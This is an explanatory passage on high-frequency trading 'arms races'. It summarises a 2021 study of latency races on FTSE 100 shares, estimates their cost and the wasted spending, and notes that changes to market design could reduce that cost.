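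The waste is hard to see in ordinary market data, which record successful trades but not failed attempts. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the messages that traders send to the exchange, which include failed attempts. It found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. A typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races accounted for about 20% of trading volume.

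The average race is worth only about half the smallest possible price move, but races are very frequent. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that they act as a tax of 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. The total at stake across the world's stock markets would be about $5 billion a year.

That figure is the size of the prize, not what firms spend on speed. Six firms account for more than 80% of the wins and losses. If six equal rivals competed for the whole prize in a Tullock contest, where each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its spending, they would together spend 83% of it, or about $4.2 billion a year. The real firms are not equal, and the fastest wins outright, so this is only a rough indication of how much could be wasted.

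As with the blockchain bots, the researchers did not track trading programs from one version to the next. Losing firms can leave and successful methods can spread, but engineers also redesign their systems deliberately. The races make trading more expensive, but the market has continued to function. An exchange can change its rules so that being a few millionths of a second faster is no longer profitable. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that market designs that eliminate latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of liquidity (what investors pay to trade immediately) by 17%.
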